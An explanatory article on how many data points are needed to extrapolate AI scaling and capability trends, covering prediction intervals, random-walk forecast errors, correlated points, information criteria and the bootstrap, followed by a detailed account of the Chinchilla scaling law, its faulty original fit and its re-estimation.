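# How many data points are needed before extrapolating AI scaling and capability trends

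## What a curve fitted to a few points can and cannot show

Extrapolation means estimating a quantity outside the range of the available observations. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) do this in two main ways. Some train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with size, training data or computing power ("compute"), and use the resulting formula, called a scaling law, to predict the performance of a larger model that would cost far more to train. A well-known example is the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Others plot the performance of the best models of each period against their release dates, draw a curve through the points, called a frontier trend, and extend it to predict future models. The evaluation organisation METR does this with the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

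Both sorts of forecast usually rest on few data points, because training runs are expensive and only a handful of models a year set records. A data point is one observation, typically one trained model with its size, compute or release date and its measured performance. Ordinary statistics can partly answer how many points are enough, and it gives exact answers for simple cases. Those answers depend on the scatter of the points, the range they cover (the span) and how far past that range the forecast reaches (the horizon). They also depend on whether the curve is of the right type and whether the points are separate pieces of evidence, which are both harder to check with little data.

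### Scatter and the width of a forecast

It helps to understand straight-line fits first, because many curves in AI forecasting become straight lines on suitable axes. Exponential growth over time is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

A point's residual is its vertical distance from the fitted line, and the typical size of the residuals, s, measures the scatter. To compute s, one squares the residuals, adds them up, divides by n − 2, where n is the number of points, and takes the square root. The divisor, called the degrees of freedom of the fit, is n − 2 because a line has two adjustable quantities, its slope and its height. Two points give no information about scatter, because a line can pass exactly through them however noisy the measurements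 are, and three points leave only one degree of freedom.

A forecaster can put two different ranges around the extended line. A confidence interval is a range for the line itself, that is, for where it would lie if data were unlimited. A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, such as the next model's score, and so includes that observation's own scatter. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, an online statistics lesson, gives the half-width of the prediction interval at a position X as

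t(n−2) · s · √(1 + 1/n + (X − x̄)²/Sxx)

x̄ is the average position of the points along the horizontal axis, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The three terms under the root represent three sources of error. The 1 is the scatter of the new observation, 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term is the uncertainty about its slope, whose effect grows with distance from the middle of the data. The multiplier t(n−2) comes from Student's t distribution. It accounts for s being an estimate, and it is very large when there are few degrees of freedom. Without the 1 under the root, the formula gives the confidence interval for the line.

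The table shows this at the 95% level for evenly spaced points and a forecast as far beyond the last point as the data span. For example, ten annual points cover nine years, so the forecast is for nine years after the last point. The last column converts the prediction interval into a factor above or below the forecast, assuming a logarithmic axis on which points typically miss the line by 0.1 in base-10 logarithms, or about 26%.

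| Points | t multiplier | Square root | Half-width, next observation | Half-width, line only | As a factor, if s = 0.1 in log10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 2.42 | 31s | 28s | about 1,200 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 2.19 | 7.0s | 6.2s | 5.0 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 1.82 | 4.2s | 3.5s | 2.6 |
| 15 | 2.16 | 1.63 | 3.5s | 2.8s | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 1.37 | 2.8s | 1.9s | 1.9 |
| No limit | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96s | 0 | 1.6 |

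Three points are close to worthless for a forecast this long, even when they look aligned. Going from three to five narrows the prediction interval more than fourfold, almost entirely because the t multiplier shrinks; the square root hardly changes. The fourth and fifth points mainly improve the estimate of the scatter and add little information about the line's direction. Beyond ten points the interval narrows slowly, and no amount of data brings it below 1.96s.

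The forecast horizon and the placement of the points each matter about as much as the number of points. With ten points, the half-width is 3.3s for a forecast half a span ahead, 4.2s at one span and 6.2s at two. If five of the ten sat at each end of the range, Sxx would be larger and the half-width at one span would drop from 4.2s to 3.3s, but nobody could see whether the relation bends in between.

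These figures hold only under the conditions Penn State lists: the true relation is a straight line, the errors are independent, they follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, and the forecast position lies within the scope of the model. Extrapolation by definition puts the last condition in doubt. A made-up example shows how far off a forecast can be when the first condition fails. The squares of the numbers 1 to 5 are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The best straight line through these five points gives 47 at position 9, which is as far beyond the last point as the last point is from the first. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 32 to 62, but the square of 9 is 81. The interval is calculated correctly, but its formula doesn't account for the possibility that the relation is not a line.

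### Errors that accumulate

Independent errors are plausible when each point is a separately trained model of a planned size, but much less so in a series over time. If a new training method lifts the best model above the trend in spring, models released in autumn will probably use it too, and progress continues from the higher level.

The simplest description of such a series is a random walk with drift. In each period the quantity changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect never fades. Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that an ordinary trend line is anchored at the centre of the data and moves little when a new point arrives, while the random-walk forecast restarts from the latest value each time.

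*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied this model to the logarithm of technology costs and worked out how large its forecast errors should be. Suppose a forecaster has seen m past steps, which takes m + 1 points, and wants to forecast τ steps ahead. Let K be the standard deviation of one shock. The derivation has four steps.

1. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the m past steps. When one adds the steps up, every value in between cancels, so the estimate is simply the last value minus the first, divided by m.
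2. The average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m, so the estimated drift has that variance too. A forecast over τ steps multiplies any error in the drift by τ, and hence its variance by τ². This part of the error has variance K²τ²/m.
3. Meanwhile τ new shocks arrive, each with variance K². Together they contribute K²τ.
4. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m).

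With five past steps and a horizon of 20, the total variance is 100K², which gives a standard error of 10K. Four-fifths of that variance comes from not knowing the drift. With 16 past steps, the variance falls to 45K² and the standard error to 6.7K. Even with unlimited past steps, the variance would be 20K² and the standard error about 4.5K, because the future shocks have not happened yet.

More points help here only if they make the history longer. Suppose the history covers T years, the forecast reaches H years ahead, and shocks add variance at a rate of σ² per year. Measuring twice as often doubles both m and τ and halves K², so the variance is still σ²(H + H²/T). The number of observations doesn't affect it because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. In Nau's example of the dollar–euro exchange rate, the drift estimated from 2,669 daily values between 1999 and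 2009 was only 0.6 standard errors away from zero, which is no clear evidence that the rate was drifting at all.

Denser measurements improve only the estimate of how large the shocks are. Farmer and Lafond show that when K is also estimated, the errors follow a t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a forecast one full span ahead, the 95% half-width is about 18 with three points, 4.5 with five, 3.3 with ten and 2.9 with thirty, in units of σ√T, the standard deviation of the shocks that build up over one span. It cannot fall below 2.8 however many points are measured in the same period, so ten points already give most of the possible narrowing. A longer span, by contrast, keeps reducing the error in the estimated drift, provided the drift has stayed the same throughout.

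Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened next. They began with 66 technologies, from industrial chemicals to hard drives, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. Many of the series had only 15 or 20 annual values. For each starting year, they fitted the drift to the latest six values (m = 5) and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts.

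The errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula for independent shocks implies, so an accurate interval would have been roughly 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond could match the errors by assuming that 63% of each year's random shock was added again the following year. When they varied the fitting window from 4 to 16 steps, errors fell as the window grew.

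There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The forecasts overlap heavily, with a single series of 20 values producing 105 of them, so Farmer and Lafond judged significance against simulated data sets with the same structure. They chose the 63% figure because it matched the errors, so the good match is partly built in, although one number had to fit 20 different horizons. They also picked the 53 technologies by looking at the whole record. This could have excluded technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which would make forecasting look easier than it was.

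The spillover affects the conclusions one can draw. Farmer and Lafond's example is the price of solar modules, for which they had 33 annual steps, a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15, both in natural logarithms. Extending this trend from 2013 to 2030 gives an expected fall by a factor of about 5.5, with a probability of about 5% that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Assuming independent shocks would have put that probability closer to 1%.

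AI forecasters have to choose whether to put time or some measure of effort on the horizontal axis. A follow-up paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), examined a similar choice using data on 51 products. It compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on cumulative production, taking future production as known. The two did about equally well because production had mostly grown at a steady exponential rate, so it carried nearly the same information as the date. The effect of production can be estimated more precisely only where production growth fluctuates a great deal. Likewise, when compute has grown smoothly over time, it is hard to separate its effect on capability from that of time.

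Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average than a fitted trend line, especially at short horizons. They also note that most of their series were much too short for the standard statistical tests that tell the two apart. Ten annual points are also too few, so it makes sense to compute the interval under each error model and to be wary of any conclusion that holds only under the narrower one.

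### What counts as a separate data point

The interval shrinks as n grows, and the easiest way to add points is to use checkpoints, the saved states of a model partway through training, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Suppose a laboratory trains five models and plots ten checkpoints of each, for a total of fifty points. The ten checkpoints from one run share the same settings, random starting values and data order, and if that run goes unusually well, all ten will tend to lie on the same side of the curve.

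By a standard formula, k points whose errors have correlation r count as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent points when estimating an average level. With k = 10 and r = 0.9, each run counts as 1.1 points, and all fifty points from five runs count as about 5.5. A forecaster who enters fifty into the interval formula claims 48 degrees of freedom instead of about three, and uses a t multiplier of 2.0 when about 3.2 would be more accurate. The value of s also comes out too small, because it mostly reflects variation within a single run and misses much of the variation between runs.

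Correlated errors also reduce the number of independent points in a time series. When neighbouring errors have a correlation of r that decays geometrically, n points are worth roughly n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones, so thirty monthly points with r = 0.5 count for about ten. Several sizes of one model family, or several variants that a developer derives from one base model, have the same problem. Each point may be a good measurement, but together they provide fewer independent tests of the trend than their number suggests.

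A frontier trend includes only models that set a record, so its points can only rise. If a hundred models were released one after another with scores drawn at random from the same distribution, about five would set a record when they came out (the expected number is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/100, or 5.2), and a line through those five would slope upwards. AI models have improved, but an upward slope through record holders is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement than the same slope through a sample chosen in some other way.

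### Good fits and overfitting

Trend charts often include an R² value, the share of the variation in the points that the curve accounts for. With few points, even a value near 1 is usually not strong support for the curve. If the vertical values are random noise with no relation to the horizontal ones, a straight line fitted to n points still has an average R² of 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three points and 0.25 for five. Each further adjustable term raises this average by another 1/(n − 1), until the curve has as many adjustable quantities as points and R² is exactly 1.

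More points do not solve the problem if the errors accumulate. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a random walk with no drift on time gives an R² of around 0.44 whatever the length of the series, and that the usual tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one. When Lafond and colleagues fitted ordinary lines to real data on the levels of cost and production, about half of their products showed a standard warning sign of spurious regression. A high R² also does not show that the curve is of the right type, since even the straight line through the five squares has an R² of 0.96.

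Overfitting happens when a flexible curve follows both the underlying relation and the scatter around it. The curve fits the existing points better but forecasts worse, because future points will scatter differently. In a short series, this can happen with very few parameters. Lafond and colleagues, citing earlier work on similar data, report that fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, suppose that a data set can reliably support about one parameter for every 10 to 20 observations. By that standard, ten points would support at most one parameter, and a straight line has two, its slope and its height.

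Information criteria are a formal way to weigh fit against flexibility. The best known is the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a curve fitted by least squares it is

AIC = n · log(σ̂²) + 2K

where σ̂² is the average squared residual and K now stands for the number of fitted quantities, with the variance of the errors counted among them. A straight line therefore has K = 3. The curve with the lowest value is the best candidate. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty 2K with K · log(n). Akaike's derivation is an approximation for large samples, and when n is small the penalty is too light. The corrected version, AICc, adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1). Burnham and Anderson recommend it unless n is more than about 40 times K, so for a straight line the correction matters below about 120 points. They call the use of plain AIC in such cases a pervasive mistake.

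With ten points the total penalties are as follows.

| Fitted quantities (K) | Example | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | straight line | 6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 4 | line with one bend term | 8 | 9.2 | 16 |
| 5 | line with two bend terms | 10 | 11.5 | 25 |

With ten data points, AICc is far stricter than BIC, even though BIC has the reputation of being the strict criterion. Adding a bend term raises the AICc penalty by 6, so the curve has to cut the sum of squared residuals by 45% to compensate. Plain AIC requires a cut of only 18%, and a useless extra term produces a cut of about 12% on average by chance. With thirty points, AICc requires a cut of only about 9%. With five points, AICc cannot test for a bend at all, because its correction has zero in the denominator when K = 4.

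Statisticians disagree about AIC and BIC, partly because they differ on the purpose of model selection. If one of the candidates is the true model, BIC will select it given enough data. The forecasting textbook chapter *Selecting predictors* recommends AICc or cross-validation instead, on the grounds that there is rarely a true model to find and that even a true model may forecast poorly if its parameters are badly estimated. Burnham and Anderson largely agree.

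The size of the difference in AIC between two curves matters more than their order. In Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a curve within 2 units of the best has substantial support, one that is 4 to 7 units behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. When several curves have support, they advise against using only the best one. Each curve instead gets a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is its distance from the best AIC, and the forecast is the weighted average. Its variance includes a term for the disagreement between the curves. For long extrapolations that term can exceed the rest of the variance, because curves that nearly coincide within the data can be far apart once they are extended by the length of the data's range.

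All of these criteria compare curves by how well they fit within the range of the data. They rank only the curves someone has proposed, using the same points and the same scale, so the top-ranked curve will still be poor if all the candidates are.

### Resampling, and tests on later data

Curves more complicated than a straight line often have no simple formula for the error bars, so researchers usually estimate them with the bootstrap. They draw n points at random from the n data points, putting each back after drawing it, so some points appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the curve to this new set, record the slope or forecast, and repeat the process thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty of the original fit.

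The bootstrap is popular for small samples, where it works worst. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, shows that the common percentile interval is too narrow when n is small, even for the mean of normally distributed data. A 95% interval should miss the true mean 2.5% of the time on each side, but this one misses 7.7% of the time on each side with five observations, 4.8% with ten, and 3.0% with forty. With five observations, the interval therefore contains the true mean only about 85% of the time. Running more resamples does not help, since they all come from the same few points. Three points have only 10 distinct resamples and five have 126, while ten have more than 92,000.

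Hesterberg also warns that the bootstrap fails altogether for the maximum of a sample. This is a problem for frontier trends, where every point is the highest result at the time. Resampling single points treats them as independent, so if they come in groups, such as points from the same training run, one has to resample whole groups. Even then, the result is normally an interval for the curve. A prediction interval must also include the scatter of a new observation. If every refit uses the same type of curve, the bootstrap cannot show that the type may be wrong.

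Only data left out of the fit can hint at how well a curve will forecast. In a held-out test, the forecaster sets some points aside, fits the curve to the rest and measures how far it misses the points set aside. Cross-validation repeats this with different points until each has been set aside once. Ordinarily, most of those points have neighbours on both sides, so cross-validation mainly tests how well the curve fills gaps. To test a forecast beyond the data, the forecaster should instead set aside the latest models for a frontier trend and the largest models for a scaling law.

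A single split of this kind can mislead, because one outlier or sudden shift in the test period may be enough to make a poor method beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). The split also uses up scarce data. SAS, a maker of statistical software, suggests in *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) holding back about 20% of the history, and at least enough to cover the intended horizon. With ten points, that means testing on two, or more if the forecast extends more than two points ahead.

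Expanding-window validation gets more tests out of a short series. It fits the curve to the earliest points, scores its forecast of later ones, adds the next point to the fit and repeats until the data run out. Farmer and Lafond's backtest was similar, but used a fixed-length window that slid along the series. Long horizons are the hardest to test, since ten points, starting from the first five, allow five forecasts one step ahead but only one forecast five steps ahead. Testing a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the fitted data reach back means fitting to at most the first half of the record, so a forecast as long as the whole record can't be tested with that record.

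When forecasters test their prediction intervals on held-out data, the intervals usually turn out too narrow. The general reason, according to Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998), is that models often predict new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, the nominal 95% intervals of one widely used family of time-series models contained only between 71% and 87% of the held-out outcomes.

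One remedy is to build the interval from the held-out errors instead of from formulas, since those errors include the effects of a wrong curve as well as other sources of error. This requires many errors, though. Even if the process stays the same, the next error has a 2/(k + 1) chance of falling outside the range of the previous k errors. Ten data points provide five one-step errors, which makes that chance one in three. Reducing it to 5% would require 39 independent past errors.

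## The Chinchilla scaling law and its re-estimation

The Chinchilla scaling law rests on far more data than most forecasts about AI. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models to find the best combination of model size and amount of training text for a fixed amount of compute. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a model should be 5.5 times as large but train on only 1.8 times as much text.

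### The formula and its three terms

The law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss L measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers must estimate from data.

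E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. A and B scale the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the terms shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, for example, doubling the model's size cuts the size term by 21%.

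The formula can be used to find the best split of training compute between model size and data. Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N for a fixed C gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. The best model size then grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and training data should grow at the same rate.

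### What Hoffmann and colleagues used it for

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different durations each and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they set nine compute budgets, from 6×10^18 to 3×10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each and fitted a parabola to find the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses of all these runs, which gave 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73.

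Hoffmann and colleagues had to decide how to spend as much compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Gopher's budget of 5.76×10^23 FLOP was 192 times the largest of the nine budgets, so this was a long extrapolation. Using the three approaches, they estimated that the best model size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the upper end of that range, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they measured, and on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

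This held-out test supported the recommendation to train smaller models on more text. But it compared only two large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues ran no tests at intermediate scales, so it could not show whether 70 billion parameters was better than 40 billion. They also found a slight bend in their data: lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of their lowest-loss points had different slopes. This suggested that the best model for a large compute budget might be even smaller.

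### How the third approach fitted five parameters

The residuals in this fit are differences between the logs of predicted and observed loss, so a residual of 0.01 is a miss of about 1%. Instead of least squares, Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals but linear for large ones. They set the threshold between the two at 0.001, so a run 5% off the curve counts about five times as much as a run 1% off, rather than 25 times as much as it would under least squares. With higher thresholds, the fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs poorly.

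No formula gives the best five values directly, so Hoffmann and colleagues searched for them with an optimiser called L-BFGS. It starts from a guess and adjusts the values in small steps until further steps barely improve the fit. Because it can get stuck in a local minimum, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result. To get error bars, they refitted the formula 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the data, which is a variant of the bootstrap.

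"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Its 80% interval for a, 0.454 to 0.455, is very narrow and excludes its own estimate of 0.46.

### The replication by Epoch AI

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat the third approach. The values originally published for it implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two approaches and the Chinchilla model had ratios close to 20.

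Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper. They converted the paper's PDF into a vector format that stores each point's coordinates and colour. The coordinates gave each model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss. The vertical axis had no tick marks, so they had to assume that the labels were centred on their values. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limits the precision of the loss to about 0.01.

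They recovered 245 points and left five out of the main analysis. Those five runs had the fewest tokens per parameter and very high losses, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. The table compares the new estimates with the published values, whose extra decimals come from comments in the paper's source files. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| | Published | Re-estimated, 240 points | Re-estimated, all 245 points |
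|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |

The published formula fitted the recovered points badly, mostly because of rounding. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. With the decimals restored, the published values still fitted clearly worse than the re-estimated ones.

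The published confidence interval for a was also suspiciously narrow, at 0.001 wide. From 4,000 bootstrap refits, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes the 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the published interval would require 2,500 times as many runs as the 240 in the refit, or 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. With 400 to 500 runs of the same kind, the interval would have been almost 0.04 wide.

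Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, confirmed the problem and explained its cause. The team had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. With a threshold of 0.001, a run that is 1% off contributes only about 0.00001, and averaging divides the total by several hundred. The improvements became so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values and the refits nearly agreed. The narrow interval therefore had little to do with how precisely the data could determine a. Very tight bootstrap intervals from a complicated fit are a reason to check that the refits start from different places and still converge.

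With the new estimates, the third approach gives about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other two. But for training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

By then, other work had relied on the faulty values. On Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list examples, including work on the cost of running models after training, a widely read blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch AI's own analyses. Similar mistakes may be hard to spot elsewhere. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omit details needed to replicate the fit.

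### Near-optimal fits that diverge

A better optimiser would have prevented the error in the Chinchilla paper, but it might still return one of many curves that fit the data almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied how far such curves can differ beyond the data. They call the problem the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for different models that describe the same data about equally well.

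They took four scaling ladders, which are sets of training runs of increasing size.

| Ladder | Runs | Largest training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, models trained on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 3.8×10^22 |
| Delphi, an open project | 81 | 3.6×10^20 |
| Chinchilla, recovered from figures | 123 | 3×10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3, recovered from figures | 133 | 1×10^22 |

Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the five-parameter formula to each ladder in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points, and recorded the fitting loss, which is the average Huber loss over all runs. They then searched for other parameter values with an equal or lower fitting loss. Among these, they picked the ones with the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the ladder's largest compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two curves by a factor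 of between 14 and 146, depending on the ladder.

These factors are so large partly because loss falls very slowly with compute. Under the 240-point estimates, at 300 times the largest Chinchilla budget, lowering the loss by 1% would take 2.3 times the compute, and lowering it by 3% would take about 18 times. A modest disagreement about loss therefore implies a large disagreement about compute. Which disagreement matters depends on whether the forecaster wants to know how good a model will be or how much compute it will take to reach a given level.

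Some of the spread also comes from imperfect optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, and the further a fit is from the minimum, the more alternative fits are at least as good. Using more starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 ladder, 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125.

Least-squares theory gives a rough estimate of how much of this spread would remain with a perfect optimiser. In least squares, the 95% confidence interval for a forecast covers the predictions of every fit whose squared error exceeds the minimum by no more than a fraction t²/(n − p), where t is the usual multiplier, n is the number of runs and p is the number of fitted parameters. For 123 runs and five parameters, this fraction is about 3%. A fit 2% above the minimum is therefore statistically as good as the best one, and the disagreement among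 such fits reflects real uncertainty. A fit 180% above the minimum is much worse, so better optimisation would probably narrow the range. The 3% threshold is approximate because the scaling law is not linear in its parameters and the fits use Huber loss instead of squared error.

The usual method of trying many starting points can't establish the minimum, so it can't show how far a fit is from it. Mlodozeniec and Frei established the minimum with branch and bound, a technique that rules out whole regions of parameter values at once.

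1. They rewrite the formula so that each input is measured relative to its smallest value in the data, and replace each exponent α with e^(−α). In this form, raising any of the five parameters can only raise the predicted loss of a training run or leave it unchanged.
2. They consider a "box" of parameter values, meaning a range for each parameter. Setting all five to their lowest values gives the lowest prediction that any fit in the box can make for a run, and setting all five to their highest values gives the highest.
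3. If the observed loss of a run lies outside these limits, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Combining these unavoidable errors over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
4. They discard the box if this bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise they cut it in half and repeat, until the best fit is provably within a chosen tolerance of the minimum.

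A variant of the search bounds the forecasts of all near-optimal fits. It keeps every box that could contain such a fit and always examines the one with the highest possible forecast. When that box contains only fits within the tolerance (plus a small margin), its highest forecast is an upper bound for all near-optimal fits. Searching for the lowest forecast in the same way gives a lower bound.

The computation needed for each bound grows quickly with the number of parameters. Each bound took less than a minute for a formula with three parameters, but there wasn't enough compute to get tight bounds for five. Mlodozeniec and Frei could therefore certify how far the standard fits were from the minimum, but they had to use a local search to find the 14-fold to 146-fold differences. A local search can miss extreme cases, so the true ranges for those fits are at least as wide as the ones they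 found.

They did compute guaranteed bounds for a synthetic example with ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP, 2% noise, and the formula E + A/C^α, where compute C is the only input. Two fits within 1% of the minimum fitting loss differed 74.6-fold in the compute they implied for the same loss at 300 times the largest training compute. At that scale, the losses predicted by all fits within 1% of the minimum ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

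Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to show the effect. The true curve's exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 partway through the data, so the fitted formula has the wrong form, and real ladders may behave better. But a 1% tolerance is very strict for ten points. By the least-squares guide above, the 95% interval for ten points and three parameters would include fits up to 80% above the minimum.

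### Why hundreds of runs leave the irreducible loss uncertain

The three sets of Chinchilla parameters in the earlier table show how such disagreements arise. They imply the following losses for models trained with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Compute (FLOP) | Published | 240 points | 245 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2×10^20 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 5 billion | 3×10^21 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
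| 70 billion | 5.9×10^23 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2×10^26 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

At 1 billion parameters, in the middle of the data, the three fits predict the same loss but divide it differently between the constant E and the data term. E is 1.69, 1.82 or 1.89, and the data term is 0.48, 0.36 or 0.28, so their sum is about 2.17 in each fit. As training data grows, the data term shrinks towards zero while E stays constant, so the predictions diverge. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the published values give a loss of 1.79, which is below the lowest loss that the 240-point fit allows for a model of any size.

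The 240 points are enough to reject the published values. But the last two columns differ only in whether the fit includes five unusual runs out of 245, and that choice changes the forecast for the largest model by 0.06.

These trade-offs occur because no run in the ladder comes close to the irreducible loss, E. At the largest of the nine compute budgets, a model with 20 tokens per parameter is still about 0.4 above E by the 240-point estimate. Assuming a higher E means the remaining loss has to fall faster to match the same runs, which requires a larger exponent and therefore a larger B. B is the height of the data term at D = 1, a single token of training data, whereas the smallest training sets had about 5 billion tokens. A slight change in the exponent therefore changes B greatly, which is why estimates of B range from 411 to 12,530 and why its value means little on its own.

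Fixing E, the irreducible loss, at zero is an extreme case of the same trade-off. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), omitting this term can easily make the estimated exponents less than half their correct size.

This also makes the fit difficult for optimisers. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the fitting error rises in different directions around the minimum and found differences of 12 orders of magnitude. The error depends strongly on the exponents and hardly at all on A and B, so an optimiser may stop before it has found the best values for those two. They propose searching only over α and β, since linear regression gives the best E, A and B for any pair of exponents. This works for squared errors, but Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that it doesn't carry over directly to the Huber loss on logarithms,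 which in their experience leads to better extrapolations.

A formula that closely fits the runs used to make it can also extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that a Chinchilla-type fit had an average Huber loss of 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ on those runs and 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times the compute. With a Huber threshold of 0.001, these values correspond to average errors of a little under 1% and about 9%.

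The advice on how to divide compute between model size and data has held up better than the individual fitted parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and concluded that its guidance is robust. One reason is that moderate mistakes in the split raise the loss only slightly. Under the 240-point estimates, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters. Building the 40-billion-parameter model that the faulty fit recommended would have raised the loss by only about 0.003.

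### Which new runs would separate the parameters

Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so adding runs like the existing ones would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. It is more efficient to choose runs for which the competing fits predict different losses. One option is a single large run, since the three fits predict losses of 1.92, 1.97 and 2.01 for a model of Chinchilla's size and training data, differences of 2% or more.

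Training a small model on a very large amount of text could help distinguish the fits with much less compute. The fits disagree mainly about how the loss divides between E and the data term, and a very large D makes the data term small even if the model is small. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the same three fits predict losses of 2.21, 2.26 and 2.30. These differences are about as large as those for Chinchilla, but the run would need only about 1% of the compute. This assumes that the effects of model size and data add up, as they do in the formula.

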